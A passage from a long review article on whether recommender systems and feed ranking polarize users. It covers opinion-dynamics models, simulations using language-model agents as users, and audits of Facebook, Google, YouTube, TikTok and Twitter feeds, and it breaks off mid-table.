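Bhalla and colleagues simulate a network in which users can remove links themselves. In each round, people drop 10% of their links, and the chance of dropping a link is proportional to the opinion gap across it. The operator then adds the same number of new links, each between a random person and a random friend of a friend, without considering anyone's opinions. A small share of links, usually 5%, represents family and colleagues and never breaks.

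Polarization rose strongly only when people dropped links to people they disagreed with and the operator suggested friends of friends. It hardly changed when only the deletions were random, and rose very slowly when only the new links were random. Dropping friends they disagree with leaves people with friends slightly more like themselves, whose own friends are also more like them. Random suggestions keep restoring contact between the camps. A kind of filter bubble can therefore form even when the operator has no information about users' opinions.

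The simulations draw innate opinions at random, so they avoid the inferred opinions that may have inflated Chitra and Musco's figures. However, the effect may be smaller in practice for two reasons. In a dense network, almost everyone is a friend of a friend, so the suggestions are nearly random and polarization stays low. Permanent links also reduce polarization. When Bhalla and colleagues tuned their artificial network to match the clustering of the Twitter data, the best fit had 25% permanent links, five times the share in their main simulations.

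### Four ways to respond to a post

Under Friedkin and Johnsen's rule, people move towards whatever they hear. *Opinion dynamics* (Starnini, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) reviews this mechanism and others, including distancing, in which people move away from an opinion, and similarity bias, in which similar people have more influence. The table compares four rules for a reader whose opinion is 0.4 on the scale from −1 to 1. The reader sees either one opposing post at −0.6, or that post and an agreeable one at 0.6.

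| Rule | After the opposing post | After both posts |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging: move towards the average of what you read | 0.300 | 0.360 |
| Biased assimilation: give more credit to what supports your side | 0.395 | 0.409 |
| Bounded confidence: ignore anything too far away | 0.400 | 0.420 |
| Repulsion: move away from anything very far away | 0.440 | 0.430 |

The step size (a tenth of the gap under plain averaging) and the strength of the bias are only illustrative, but the direction in which the reader moves matters. After one opposing post, the reader moves towards it, barely moves, stays put or moves away, depending on the model. After a balanced pair of posts, the reader becomes more moderate only under plain averaging.

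**Biased assimilation.** In a 1979 experiment, Lord and colleagues gave people on both sides of an issue the same inconclusive evidence, and both sides became more extreme. Dandekar, Goel and Lee (2012), in *Biased Assimilation, Homophily and the Dynamics of Polarization*, turned this into a rule for how opinions change. Opinions run from 0 to 1, and an opinion of 0.7 counts as 0.7 support for the first position and 0.3 for the second. A person at *x* multiplies the support they hear for the first position by *xᵇ* and the support for the second by (1 − *x*)*ᵇ*, then averages. The exponent *b* sets the strength of the bias, and when it is 0 the rule becomes DeGroot's plain averaging.

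If a person's bias is above 1 and their sources never change, their opinion ends at 1 if it starts above a threshold and at 0 if it starts below it. With balanced sources the threshold is 0.5. If 60% of what people read supports the first position and their bias is 2, the threshold drops to 0.4. A slanted feed therefore changes which extreme some people reach, but nearly everyone reaches an extreme even with a balanced feed.

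Dandekar and colleagues also applied this rule to a network where people mostly know others like themselves. Opinions polarized when the bias was at least 1. Below that, people reached consensus or went on disagreeing without moving further apart. Under plain averaging, opinions never polarized, however segregated the network, so they concluded that mixing with similar people isn't enough to cause polarization. They measure divergence by the gaps in opinion between linked people, which Chitra and Musco call disagreement, and compare it with its level before anyone talked. Their result is therefore compatible with Chitra and Musco's model, in which an operator can make a network more polarized than it would otherwise have been, even though talking brings everyone closer together.

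Polarization also depends on the recommendation algorithm. Dandekar and colleagues analysed three simplified algorithms and found that the one that recommends the item with the highest relevance score always polarizes users, biased or not. The other two randomly pick an item the user already likes and recommend a similar one, and they polarize only biased users.

In **bounded-confidence** models, people average only the opinions within a certain distance of their own. A filter that hid posts outside that range would change nobody's opinion directly, since users already ignore those posts, but it could still affect opinions indirectly through the network. *Segregation Before Polarization* (Zhao, Sasahara and Chen, 2026) simulates 500 users who count only posts within 0.45 of their own opinion, on a scale from −1 to 1. From time to time, they unfollow someone outside that range and instead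 follow someone whose recommended post they agree with.

Zhao and colleagues compared a feed that recommends posts by opinion with one that recommends accounts with shared contacts. Under the opinion-based feed, the network typically split into like-minded clusters before opinions diverged. Polarization came late but ended up more intense. Under the contact-based feed, opinions tended to diverge before the network split. If real platforms behave like the opinion-based feed, a study lasting a few months could find echo chambers but miss polarization that develops later.

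If people recoil from distant views, a more varied feed can push them apart. Araújo (2026), in *Radicalization Kinetics under Algorithmic Exposure in a Stochastic Multiplex Model*, simulated 200 people who influence one another in person and online. Online, opinions less than 0.3 apart attract, opinions 0.3 to 0.9 apart have no effect, and opinions further apart repel. Each person's feed has ten slots for accounts, so each new account replaces an old one.

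Araújo tested three feeds: one that favours similar opinions, one that ignores opinions, and one that favours posts at a provocative distance of 0.8. Without repulsion, the neutral feed reduced fragmentation, while the similarity feed preserved separate groups. With repulsion, the neutral feed became the most divisive, with the variance of opinions reaching 0.98, compared with 0.89 under the provocative feed and 0.66 under the similarity feed. This variance is 0.33 when opinions are spread evenly over the scale and can be at most 1.

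The results differ because the feeds show people the other camp at different rates. When two camps at *y* and −*y* are far enough apart to repel each other, they separate at a speed proportional to *y* × *p*, where *p* is the share of slots that show the other camp. The neutral feed keeps *p* at one half. With the camps at 0.6 and −0.6, *p* is 0.998 under the provocative feed and 0.008 under the similarity feed, so the camps separate fastest at first under the provocative feed. Once they pass 0.8 and −0.8, though, that feed shows people the other camp less often than the neutral feed does, and the separation almost stops near the ends of the scale. The similarity feed still drives the camps to the ends, but in this simplified calculation it takes about 400 times as long as the neutral feed.

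The result depends on repulsion being common, which Araújo calls contested. Laboratory experiments have found little sign of it, and the long-term study that supports it was about teenagers' taste in clothes. The model fits a field experiment in which Republicans who saw liberal posts for a month became more conservative, but Araújo did not calibrate it to any data.

### A loop between one user and a recommender

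A recommender could also polarize people who never talk to one another. In Rossi and colleagues' 2021 model of a single user, a recommender tuned purely for engagement steers the user towards extreme positions, which in turn increase engagement.

De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca (2026), in *Recommender Systems as Control Systems*, give a simple version of the loop. A user's opinion *x* lies between 0 and 1. If it is above 0.5, the recommender shows content with the stance 1, and otherwise content with the stance 0. The user then moves a fraction α of the way towards it:

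*new x = (1 − α)x + α × (stance shown)*

With α = 0.1, two users who start at 0.52 and 0.48 are at 0.94 and 0.06 after twenty recommendations. The difference between them grows from 0.04 to 0.88, although neither has heard from the other or from anyone else.

This happens because the content is always more extreme than the user. If the recommender matched opinions exactly and showed the first user a stance of 0.52, that user would stay at 0.52. Besides a preference for agreement, the loop therefore requires either that extreme posts hold attention better than moderate ones or that there are no moderate posts to show. The user also has no innate opinion to return to and no friends who might disagree.

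De Pasquale and colleagues suggest mixing in content with a random stance. In their simulations this reduced both polarization and engagement, as expected when engagement is defined as alignment. But if one recommendation in five is random, the average stance shown to a user above 0.5 is still 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9, so most users drift most of the way to an extreme.

Mariano and Frasca (2026), in *Optimal Control Synthesis of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks*, extended the loop to users who have friends, several topics to think about and inner beliefs that pull them back. Their operator earns a reward for matching users' opinions and pays penalties for polarization, for moving users away from where they would otherwise settle, and for pushing content too hard. When the weights are the same for all users and topics, the design is certain to be stable if

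*polarization penalty + drift penalty > (engagement reward)² / (4 × effort penalty)*

An operator that doubles the reward for engagement must quadruple the combined penalty on the left to keep this guarantee. In *Pathological Regimes of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks* (2026), Mariano and Frasca add a penalty for recommending content far from a user's present view, and list what can go wrong when such conditions fail. Under some weights opinions grow without limit, and under others no best policy exists. Real opinions can't grow without limit, so these results are better read as a warning about badly chosen objectives than as a forecast.

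### Simulations with language-model agents

The models described so far represent a post as a number. Some researchers now replace the equations with language models that act as users, reading posts and deciding what to do. In *Can We Fix Social Media?*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) built a platform of 500 such agents, with profiles based on respondents to the American National Election Studies, a long-running survey. The agents could post, repost and follow each other. Each saw ten posts at a time, five from accounts it followed and five popular ones from accounts it didn't.

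After 10,000 steps the agents had divided along party lines. The E–I index, which runs from −1 when all links stay within groups to 1 when all cross between them, averaged −0.84, so only about 8% of follow links crossed. Larooij and Törnberg stress that this happened without a complex recommendation algorithm, although half the feed favoured popular posts. Showing the strangers' posts in chronological order did not reduce the division, and showing more posts from the other party made little difference. Favouring posts that scored well on empathy and reasoning helped most, raising the share of cross-party links to about 13%.

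These results concern who follows whom and don't show whether anyone's opinions would change. They also depend on how the language model portrays partisans, who may be more loyal than real ones. Still, agents that chose whom to follow formed a divided network with or without engagement-based ranking, which suggests that ranking isn't to blame for every divided network.

In *Polarization Dynamics under Algorithmic Recommendations in LLM-Based Online Social Networks*, Safarpoor Dehkordi, Nasim and colleagues (2026) tracked the opinions of 100 agents that discussed remote work for 200 steps. After each post, the language model chose every recipient's new position from eleven levels. The operator either added 200 links at the start or showed each post to four extra agents. It chose the links or extra agents by shared contacts, or by a mixture of closeness in the network and similarity of opinion.

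Without recommendations, the variance of opinions ended at 0.64. With them, it was 0.05 to 0.12 higher, depending on the method, and all four increases were statistically significant. But recommendations also led agents to read more posts. When the researchers stopped each run at the baseline's number of exposures, the differences shrank to between 0.04 and 0.08, so some of the effect came simply from reading more posts. The remaining differences are small compared with the variation between runs, which had a standard deviation of around 0.15.

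The agents' behavior contradicts the mathematical models. The 200 extra links nearly doubled the size of the network, and under Wang and Kleinberg's theorem they could not have raised the sum of polarization and disagreement. Polarization rose among the agents, and a likely reason is that they often don't average opinions. After a message from the opposite side, they moved further towards their own side in 27% to 40% of cases, depending on the language model. Even a more moderate message from their own side made them more extreme about a fifth of the time. Tone also affected the agents, which an equation based only on a post's stance can't account for. When the researchers added one dismissive sentence to a post, disagreeing readers moved towards its author by 0.06 on average instead of 0.23.

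So far, researchers have only narrowly tested whether people behave like this. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026) compares 13,835 agents with human participants in a test of adding verified news to feeds. Engagement with news changed in the same direction in both groups, and to a similar degree for the same amount of added news. This supports using agents to predict what people will click on or share, but it provides little evidence about whether agents can predict how people's political opinions change.

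### What a model can establish

A model can prove that a mechanism is possible and identify the conditions it requires. Chitra and Musco's filter depends on like-minded posts crowding out opposing ones, Bhalla and colleagues' friend suggestions depend on users dropping people they disagree with, and Araújo's neutral feed depends on readers recoiling from distant opinions. Researchers can look for these conditions in real feeds and people. A model can also refute a claim that something must happen. Wang and Kleinberg's theorem shows that recommending agreeable friends does not necessarily polarize a network.

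Choosing between the models requires evidence about how people form opinions. Wang and Kleinberg defend the Friedkin-Johnsen rule as the only one whose predictions have been confirmed by a sustained line of experiments on human subjects, though only in fairly small groups. People may also follow different rules on different subjects. For example, they might average their friends' views about a restaurant but move further away from a stranger's views about abortion.

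None of these models can show how large a feed's effect is on real users. Chitra and Musco's 700-fold rise depends on how much weight they gave innate opinions, and Safarpoor Dehkordi and colleagues' rise of 0.05 to 0.12 depends on how the language models that simulate the users respond to posts about remote work.

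## How one-sided people's feeds are, and who makes them so

The models depend on how much people hear from the other side, which researchers were able to measure for almost all American Facebook users in 2020. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) used the company's internal records for about 231 million adults who logged in at least once a month. A Facebook classifier scored each user from 0 (left) to 1 (right), and pages and groups received the average score of their audiences. Sources at 0.4 or below counted as liberal, those at 0.6 or above as conservative, and the rest as neither.

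Between June and September 2020, the median Facebook user got 50.4% of what they saw from like-minded sources and 14.7% from cross-cutting ones. Like-minded sources supplied more than three-quarters of the feed for 20.6% of users and less than a quarter for 23.1%. People who opened Facebook every day had almost the same mix as everyone else. Political posts made up only 6.9% of what the median user saw, and news 6.7%, so much of the like-minded content was ordinary posts from people who shared the user's politics.

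These figures show that feeds lean towards the user's side and that extreme cases are a minority, but they don't show whether users or Facebook are responsible for the lean.

### From friends' posts to clicks

In *Exposure to ideologically diverse news and opinion on Facebook*, Bakshy, Messing and Adamic (2015), who all worked for Facebook, tried to divide the responsibility for one-sided feeds by following news stories through successive stages. They studied 10.1 million American users who stated a political leaning in their profiles, over six months from July 2014. They selected 226,000 links to stories about politics, national news or world affairs, and scored each story from −1 to 1 by the average leaning of the users who shared it. Stories from Fox News averaged 0.80 and stories from the Huffington Post −0.65.

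The table shows the share of stories that were cross-cutting at each stage. Bakshy and colleagues report the first two rows directly. The last two are approximations based on their estimates of how much ranking and clicking changed the mix, with every story that was not cross-cutting counted as like-minded.

| Stage | Liberals | Conservatives |
|---|---|---|
| Shared by random users | 45% | 40% |
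| Shared by the user's friends | 24% | 35% |
| Shown in the feed | about 23% | about 34% |
| Clicked | about 21% | about 30% |

Ranking made cross-cutting stories 8% less likely than like-minded ones to appear on liberals' screens, and 5% less likely to appear on conservatives'. Among stories that appeared, liberals were 6% less likely to click on cross-cutting ones than on like-minded ones, and conservatives were 17% less likely. The click figures are adjusted for position because people click more on stories near the top.

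Bakshy and colleagues concluded that individual choices limit exposure to opposing views more than algorithms do. If "choices" means clicks, their figures support this for conservatives, but for liberals the algorithm's ranking had a slightly larger effect than clicks. Liberals' exposure to opposing views dropped most at an earlier stage, between what random users shared and what liberals' friends shared. People partly choose their friends, but Facebook also suggests them, and the study could not separate the two influences.

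The study drew strong criticism on the day it appeared. In Social Media Collective's *The Facebook “It’s Not Our Fault” Study* (2015), Christian Sandvig pointed out that only 9% of Facebook users stated a political affiliation, and that the researchers could interpret only 46% of those statements. This left about 4% of users, who probably read political news differently from others. Hargittai (2015), in *Why doesn’t Science publish important methods info prominently?*, objected that the journal let the researchers describe this selection only in the supplementary material.

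Bakshy and colleagues replied in *Ideologically diverse news, an agenda for future research* (2015) that their sample was 25% of active American adults on Facebook. The two percentages have different denominators. The sample's 10.1 million people are 25% of about 40 million, which is far fewer than all American users, so the larger group presumably includes only people who met the study's other conditions, such as logging in on most days. The sample had a higher share of men and frequent users than Facebook as a whole. In a preliminary analysis, people with weaker political leanings had more cross-cutting content at every stage, which suggests that the study overstates how one-sided the average user's feed was.

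Sandvig's other objection would apply to any sample. He argued that it makes no sense to ask whether users' choices or the algorithm matters more, because users choose from what the algorithm has already filtered, and the algorithm learns from their earlier choices. He compared the question to asking whether smoking or coal mining is more dangerous when everyone studied is a miner who smokes. On his reading, the study found that Facebook's algorithm modestly increased selectivity, and the company's researchers presented this as an alibi. The researchers stated that Facebook had placed no restrictions on the design or publication beyond its data policy and ethics review. But nobody outside the company could repeat the study on new data without its help.

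Sandvig is right that the stages interact, but estimating each stage's effect separately is still useful. If Facebook had kept everyone's friends the same and shown their stories without regard to politics, the cross-cutting share would have risen by one or two percentage points. This effect is small, and it applies to a 2014 feed that consisted mostly of posts from accounts users had chosen to connect with.

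### Counting websites or counting stories

González-Bailón and colleagues (2023), in *Asymmetric ideological segregation in exposure to political news on Facebook*, repeated the analysis for the 2020 election with 208 million American users, which removed the problem of the 4%. They compared the political news that users could have seen in their feeds with what they saw and what they engaged with. They report that segregation was high and increased at each stage, and that conservatives made up almost the entire audience for a large part of the news.

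Segregation here means how far liberals and conservatives see different things. The usual index, which Gentzkow and Shapiro introduced in 2011, is

*segregation = Σⱼ (Cⱼ/C) × shareⱼ − Σⱼ (Lⱼ/L) × shareⱼ*

*Cⱼ* and *Lⱼ* are the numbers of conservative and liberal views of item *j*, *C* and *L* are the totals over all items, and *shareⱼ* is the conservative share of item *j*'s views. The index is the average conservative share for the items conservatives view, minus the average conservative share for the items liberals view. It is 0 when both groups divide their views among the items in the same proportions and 1 when they view none of the same items.

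The segregation index depends on what counts as an item. Suppose a website has two stories, each viewed 100 times, and conservatives account for 90 views of the first and 10 of the second. Half of the website's views come from conservatives, so the index is 0 if the item is the website. If the item is the story, the index is 0.82 − 0.18 = 0.64. This happens at real newspapers. Researchers usually classify the Wall Street Journal as centrist or center-right, but Green and colleagues found that very few of its stories circulate among a centrist audience, according to Crooked Timber's *Unbundling and Abundance*. Some circulate only on the right and others only on the left.

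Whether Facebook's ranking appears to increase segregation depends on whether researchers count websites or individual stories. Solomon Messing, who co-authored the 2015 study and had since left Facebook, argued in *Are algorithmic bias claims supported?* (2023) that segregation clearly increases between what users could have seen and what they saw only when researchers count websites. When they count stories, segregation is higher at both stages, but ranking makes no meaningful difference overall. His longer analysis, *Disaggregating 'Ideological Segregation'* (2023), suggests a possible reason. If links to sites with a mixed audience, such as YouTube or Reddit, rank poorly, fewer of them appear in the feed. Segregation by website then rises even if the individual stories people see are no more one-sided than before.

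González-Bailón and Lazer reply that the overall figure hides differences. Ranking increased segregation in content from users and pages but greatly reduced it in content from groups. It also increased segregation among people who engaged most with politics. Polarization, measured separately by how many stories had audiences far to one side, rose after ranking whether the researchers counted websites or stories. The one-sided cluster on the right also grew.

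Messing's point about the overall index is persuasive, because counting websites treats very different stories as the same. But an average of zero can result from an increase in one part of the feed and a decrease in another, and Facebook decides how much of each part to show. Both sides agree that the comparison leaves out the effect of the friends, pages and groups Facebook suggests.

Messing also noticed that in the 2020 data, ranking seemed to show both liberals and conservatives more liberal content. Messing suspects that posts that broke or nearly broke Facebook's rules were more often conservative, so the pattern may reflect how Facebook treated those posts. Such a shift gives conservatives more cross-cutting content and liberals less, so it doesn't fit the simple idea that the operator gives each side what it likes.

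### Search engines and the open web

Flaxman, Goel and Rao (2016), in *Filter Bubbles, Echo Chambers, and Online News*, analyzed the browsing histories of about 50,000 Americans who regularly read news online. The articles people reached through social networks and search engines differed more in political slant from reader to reader than the articles they reached by visiting news sites directly. But social networks and search engines also exposed readers to more material from the political side they liked less.

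An example shows how both findings can be true. Suppose a woman goes straight to her usual newspaper and reads five articles, each scoring −0.1 on a scale from −1 (left) to 1 (right). Through social media, she instead reads four at −0.6 and one at 0.6. Her average moves from −0.1 to −0.36, further from that of a similar reader on the right, although she now sees one opposing article instead of none. Flaxman and colleagues also found that most news reading came from direct visits to mainstream outlets, which limited the importance of both effects. Their results cover only active news readers.

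In *Engagement Outweighs Exposure to Partisan and Unreliable News within Google Search*, Robertson, Green and colleagues (2022) recorded both the search results people saw and the ones they clicked. Volunteers installed a browser extension that saved copies of their Google results pages during the 2018 and 2020 American elections. The researchers scored each news site from −1 (shared only by Democrats in a large panel of Twitter users) to 1 (shared only by Republicans in the panel). The table gives the difference in average score between strong Republicans and strong Democrats.

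| What the researchers measured | 2018 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Results people saw on Google | 0.062 | 0.037 |
| Results they followed | 0.106 | 0.096 |
| All the news sites they visited | 0.206 | 0.134 |

Google showed the two groups nearly the same results, and the remaining difference was largely due to age, other personal characteristics and the wording of searches. People then chose more partisan sites than Google had offered. These findings agree with Weisberg's 2011 trial with five people, but draw on results pages from 276 people in the first wave and 459 in the second.

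Two features of the design bias the study toward this conclusion. Robertson and colleagues scored whole websites, so they could not detect whether Google sent Democrats and Republicans to different stories on the same site. The last row also doesn't measure choice alone, because people may have reached some of those sites through a recommendation on Facebook or another platform. Comparing the results people saw with the ones they followed avoids the second problem, and the gap between Democrats and Republicans is still wider for the links they followed.

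### Two ways to test YouTube

When users follow YouTube's recommendations, each video they watch affects what the system recommends next. Researchers often test such systems with bots, automated accounts that watch videos according to a fixed rule. Muhammad Haroon and colleagues (2023) ran about 100,000 bots that each watched videos with a given political slant and then followed YouTube's recommendations. The system recommended videos that matched the slant, and for right-leaning accounts the match grew stronger as they followed more recommendations. Channels the researchers classed as problematic, such as conspiracy channels, also became more common, but never made up more than 2.5% of recommendations.

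Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) argue in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* that an audit of this kind cannot show what the recommender causes, because it doesn't show what the same user would have watched without following recommendations. They built their bots from sequences of 120 videos that individuals in a panel of 87,988 Americans had watched on desktop computers between October 2021 and December 2022.

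For each sequence, four logged-in bots watch the same first 60 videos, so that YouTube has the same evidence about all four. Then they separate. The control bot goes on to watch the 60 videos the real person watched next. The second bot always takes the "up next" video at the top of the sidebar, the third picks at random from the top 30 videos in the sidebar, and the fourth picks at random from the top 15 on the homepage. The researchers score the political slant of the videos and subtract:

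*preference = slant of what the user watched − slant of what the recommender supplied*

A positive result means the person watched more partisan videos than a bot that followed only YouTube's recommendations. All four bots began with the same 60-video history, so that history can't have caused the difference.

The experiment used 125 people, 32 with centrist viewing and 93 with varying amounts of far-right viewing. For centrists, the three rule-following bots and the control bot ended up with similar videos. For far-right viewers, all three rule-following bots watched videos that were less partisan than the control's, with the largest gap for the heaviest viewers. The homepage was the most moderate source of recommendations. Videos did not become steadily more extreme the longer a bot followed recommendations.

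A second experiment tested how quickly YouTube's recommendations changed when bots that had watched far-right videos switched to moderate ones. Far-right recommendations had almost disappeared from the sidebar after about 30 moderate videos, whether the bot had previously watched 30 far-right videos or 120. The homepage changed more slowly, and took longer when the bot had watched more far-right videos.

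The disagreement with Haroon and colleagues is smaller than it looks because the two methods use different baselines. Suppose far-right videos are 2% of what YouTube recommends to a new account, 30% of what it recommends to a far-right viewer, and 60% of what that viewer watches. An audit that compares 30% with 2% finds that YouTube adapts to the user's politics. A study using counterfactual bots compares 30% with 60% and finds that YouTube has a moderating effect. Both findings are correct. The first comparison is enough to test for a filter bubble in Pariser's sense, but testing whether the recommender pushes people further than they would go themselves requires something closer to the second.

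Counterfactual bots do not show what would happen if YouTube had no recommender, either. The real people in the panel saw recommendations throughout and probably found some of their far-right videos that way, but the calculation attributes all of those videos to preference. A person looking for a far-right video may also need only one among thirty suggestions, which a bot picking at random will usually miss.

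The choice of sequences may also exaggerate the gap. Hosseinmardi and colleagues classified people using all 120 videos, including the 60 that only the control bot watched. Someone who became a heavy far-right viewer halfway through would therefore count as one, although the other three bots' histories would show little sign of it. At most, the design shows that passively accepting YouTube's suggestions in 2021 and 2022 led to less partisan viewing than far-right users' actual habits did.

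On short-video feeds, the operator chooses nearly everything and the user mostly decides when to swipe. Hazem Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested TikTok before the 2024 American election with 323 experiments on accounts they had trained to favour one party. Republican accounts got about 11.8% more recommendations matching their own party than Democratic accounts did, while Democratic accounts got about 7.5% more matching the opposing party than Republican accounts did. This suggests that TikTok's feed was more one-sided for Republicans. But the accounts followed fixed rules, as in the audit by Haroon and colleagues, so the study cannot show how these feeds compare with what real users would have chosen.

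### Whose exposure, and what counts as exposure

In a systematic review of 129 studies, David Hartmann and colleagues (2025) found that evidence for echo chambers varies with the method used. Studies of who connects with whom on social media tend to support their existence, while studies of what people see across all their sources, often surveys, tend to reject it. Both findings may be correct, since a person can repost only allies on X and still watch the same television news as everyone else.

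People overreport in surveys how much news they consume. *Ideological self-selection in online news exposure* adds that people who move quickly between sites, or arrive at news through social media, have particular trouble remembering what they saw. Browsing records avoid these problems but miss news from television and conversation.

Averages can also hide a small group whose habits are very different. In Robertson and colleagues' 2020 data, unreliable sites made up only 1.86% of the average participant's news visits, but about 12% of participants accounted for 90% of all visits to those sites. Unreliable news in search results was less concentrated, with 25% of participants accounting for 90% of it. In Hosseinmardi and colleagues' panel, only 1.12% of the sequences were mostly far-right viewing. An operator could barely affect the average user and still greatly affect a group of this size,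 which would be more than two million people on a platform with 200 million users.

Clicks and exposure also measure different things. Viewers in the 2014 Facebook data clicked on only 7% of the political and other serious news in their feeds, but Bakshy and colleagues note that people may read a headline and summary without clicking. People who see an opposing source may also not consider it with an open mind. The political scientist Diana Mutz, quoted by Social Media Collective, observed that people who care deeply about politics may follow the other side to mock it or argue against it. None of these measures records tone, so a feed can keep the same political balance while its posts become more hostile.

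### When users try to change the feed

A feed that matches someone's taste may be harmless if it changes when the person's taste changes. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Potential to Escape Filter Bubbles*, propose a way to measure whether it does. They use a language model to simulate 200 users with the profiles of real people, and a recommender serves these users for eight rounds. In one run the users try to broaden their tastes, and in another they rely on the recommender. The score is the number of different categories recommended in the first run divided by the number in the second. A score near 1 means that trying to escape makes little difference.

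In tests with films and books, users' behaviour sometimes affected variety more than the choice of algorithm did. Adding a few random recommendations did little to raise the score. This is less surprising than Feng and colleagues suggest, because random items could broaden what everybody sees without changing the score, as long as they increase variety by the same proportion in both runs.

Liu, Shivaram and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Empowering Users with Greater System Control Affect News Filter Bubbles?*, recruited 102 American voters in late 2021 and built each a personal recommender for political news. Each recommender started from the person's answers to questions on eleven topics, such as guns and taxes, and drew on 35,000 articles from sources rated from −2 (extreme liberal) to 2 (extreme conservative). Everyone voted 30 articles up or down, and the recommender learned from every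 vote. Half the participants could also open a page that showed the political leaning and level of interest the system had inferred for each topic, and change them with sliders.

The researchers measured extremeness as the average distance of the top 200 recommended articles from 0. Over the session it fell by 0.20 among people with sliders and by 0.08 among those without, but the difference between the groups was not statistically significant. The sliders mattered more for some users. People whose recommendations were most extreme at the start reduced extremeness by 0.40 with the sliders, while similar people without them hardly changed it. Slider users who started with the most moderate recommendations made them 0.15 more extreme.

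Giving people sliders to control their feeds did not make the feeds more diverse. Diversity, on a scale from 0 (every article has the same rating) to 1 (all five ratings are equally common), fell by 0.17 with the sliders and 0.16 without. Moving to the center can reduce diversity, since a feed made up entirely of articles rated 0 is moderate but uniform. These results are tentative because the finer comparisons had about 17 people per group and sessions lasted about an hour. None of the differences in extremeness between the two groups would pass the stricter threshold Liu and colleagues give for testing several hypotheses at once.

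The researchers also found support for Pariser's concern that people don't notice the filter. After the session, participants without sliders tended to agree that they had seen politically diverse articles, but their agreement dropped substantially after they saw a chart of the articles' ratings.

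## What ranking for engagement amplifies

The rival to the filter-bubble account is that a feed can divide its users while showing them plenty of posts from the other side, if those posts are the most hostile ones available. The hostility can also come from a user's own side. A liberal who sees hardly any posts by conservatives may still see many posts by liberals attacking conservatives.

If ranking creates filter bubbles, users should see fewer cross-cutting posts with it than without it. The rival account, which mainly concerns affective polarization, predicts that ranking will show them angrier posts and at least as many cross-cutting ones.

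### How a feed audit works

Feed audits can test both predictions. Researchers record the posts at the top of a user's ranked feed and the posts that the same user, or a similar one, would see under a baseline. They label both sets for traits such as political side or anger, and call a kind of post amplified if it appears more often in the ranked feed. If the baseline is a chronological feed, someone who follows many angry people will see many angry posts in both feeds, and researchers count only the extra anger in the ranked one as amplification.

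Twitter had an unusually large baseline of its own. When it introduced ranking in 2016, it left a random 1% of its users on chronological feeds. Huszár, Hardt and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter*, compared this group, nearly two million accounts active each day, with a sample of users who had ranked feeds. They tracked tweets from 3,634 accounts of national legislators in seven countries between April and August 2020, and calculated

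*amplification = (share of ranked-feed users reached) / (share of chronological-feed users reached) − 1*

A result of 100% means that ranking doubled the number of people a party reached. In six of the seven countries, the largest mainstream party of the right gained more than its counterpart on the left. In the seventh, Germany, the difference was not significant. Canada's Conservatives gained 167% and its Liberals 43%, while in Britain the Conservatives gained 176% and Labour 112%. Far-left and far-right parties generally gained less than moderate ones.

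When Huszár and colleagues compared individual politicians, however, party made no detectable difference to how much ranking amplified them. Both results can hold because a party's reach counts each person once, even if that person sees several of its politicians. Suppose two politicians from the same party each reach 100 people through chronological feeds, with no overlap, and ranking doubles each audience. The party's reach grows from 200 to 400 if the audiences remain separate, but stays at 200 if both politicians are now shown to the same people.

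The study provides only limited evidence about polarization. A party's reach doesn't show whether supporters or opponents saw its tweets, and greater reach for one side isn't polarization. The comparison probably also understates the effect of ranking, because people with chronological feeds saw tweets that people with ranked feeds had shared.

### Angrier posts, and no shortage of opponents

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) examined the tone of tweets as well as their politics. In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 American Twitter users, about three-quarters of them left-leaning. A browser extension saved the first ten tweets in each user's ranked feed, and the researchers fetched the ten newest tweets from the accounts that user followed. Some users took part up to four times, for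 a total of 1,730 pairs of feeds.

The users then saw the tweets from both feeds in a random order. For each tweet, they rated the author's emotions and their own, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it. If a tweet was political, they also judged which way it leaned, whether its author attacked the opposing side, and whether it made them feel better or worse about people on the left and right.

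Ranking raised the anger that readers saw in tweets by 0.47 standard deviations, a unit based on how much users' chronological feeds differ from one another. It also raised partisan hostility by 0.24 and worsened readers' feelings about their opponents by 0.17. In the study's preprint, *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), 62% of political tweets in the ranked feeds expressed anger, compared with 52% in the chronological feeds, and 44% expressed partisan hostility, compared with 37%. Readers felt worse about the other side after 38% of political tweets in the ranked feeds and 34% in the chronological ones.

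Most tweets weren't political, so hostile ones made up only 11.6% of the ranked feeds and 8.5% of the chronological ones. Someone who reads thirty tweets would therefore see about one more hostile tweet in a ranked feed than in a chronological one.

The preprint also breaks down the political tweets by the side on which readers placed them.

| Political tweets | Left-leaning readers: chronological → ranked | Right-leaning readers: chronological → ranked |
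|---|---|---|
| From the reader's side | 49% → 50% | 42% → 44% |
| Moderate | 43% → 34% | 37% → 35% |
| From the other side | 6% → 10% | 17% → 13% |
| From the other side's far end | 2% → 6% | 4% → 8% |

For left-leaning readers, ranking doubled the share of cross-cutting tweets from 8% to 16%. For right-leaning readers, the share stayed at 21%, but more of those tweets came from the far left. These figures fit the rival account far better than the filter bubble account. However, readers labeled the tweets themselves, and they may see an opponent's angry tweet as more extreme than it is. When the researchers used the language model GPT-4 to label the tweets instead, they also found more partisanship and hostility in the ranked feeds.

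Elon Musk's account may explain part of the increase for left-leaning readers. His tweets filled 1,387 of roughly 17,300 places in the ranked feeds, compared with 151 in the chronological ones, a far bigger gain than anyone else's. The news outlet Platformer alleged at the time that Twitter had artificially boosted Musk's posts, which Musk denied. If left-leaning readers counted many of his tweets as right-wing politics, the audit's result partly reflects unusual conditions at Twitter during those two weeks.

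### Ranking by what users say they want

Readers slightly preferred the ranked tweets overall, but they didn't want 22% of the political tweets in their ranked feeds, compared with 16% in the chronological feeds. Twitter's own experiments had nevertheless found that people spend more time on the site with a ranked feed, so what holds their attention evidently differs from what they ask for.

Milli and colleagues therefore simulated a feed based on stated preferences. They pooled the tweets each user had rated, picked the ten the user most wanted to see, and broke ties at random. In a variant, they broke ties in favour of tweets without partisan hostility. The table gives average results for all four feeds.

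| | Chronological | Engagement | Stated preference | Stated preference, ties against hostility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
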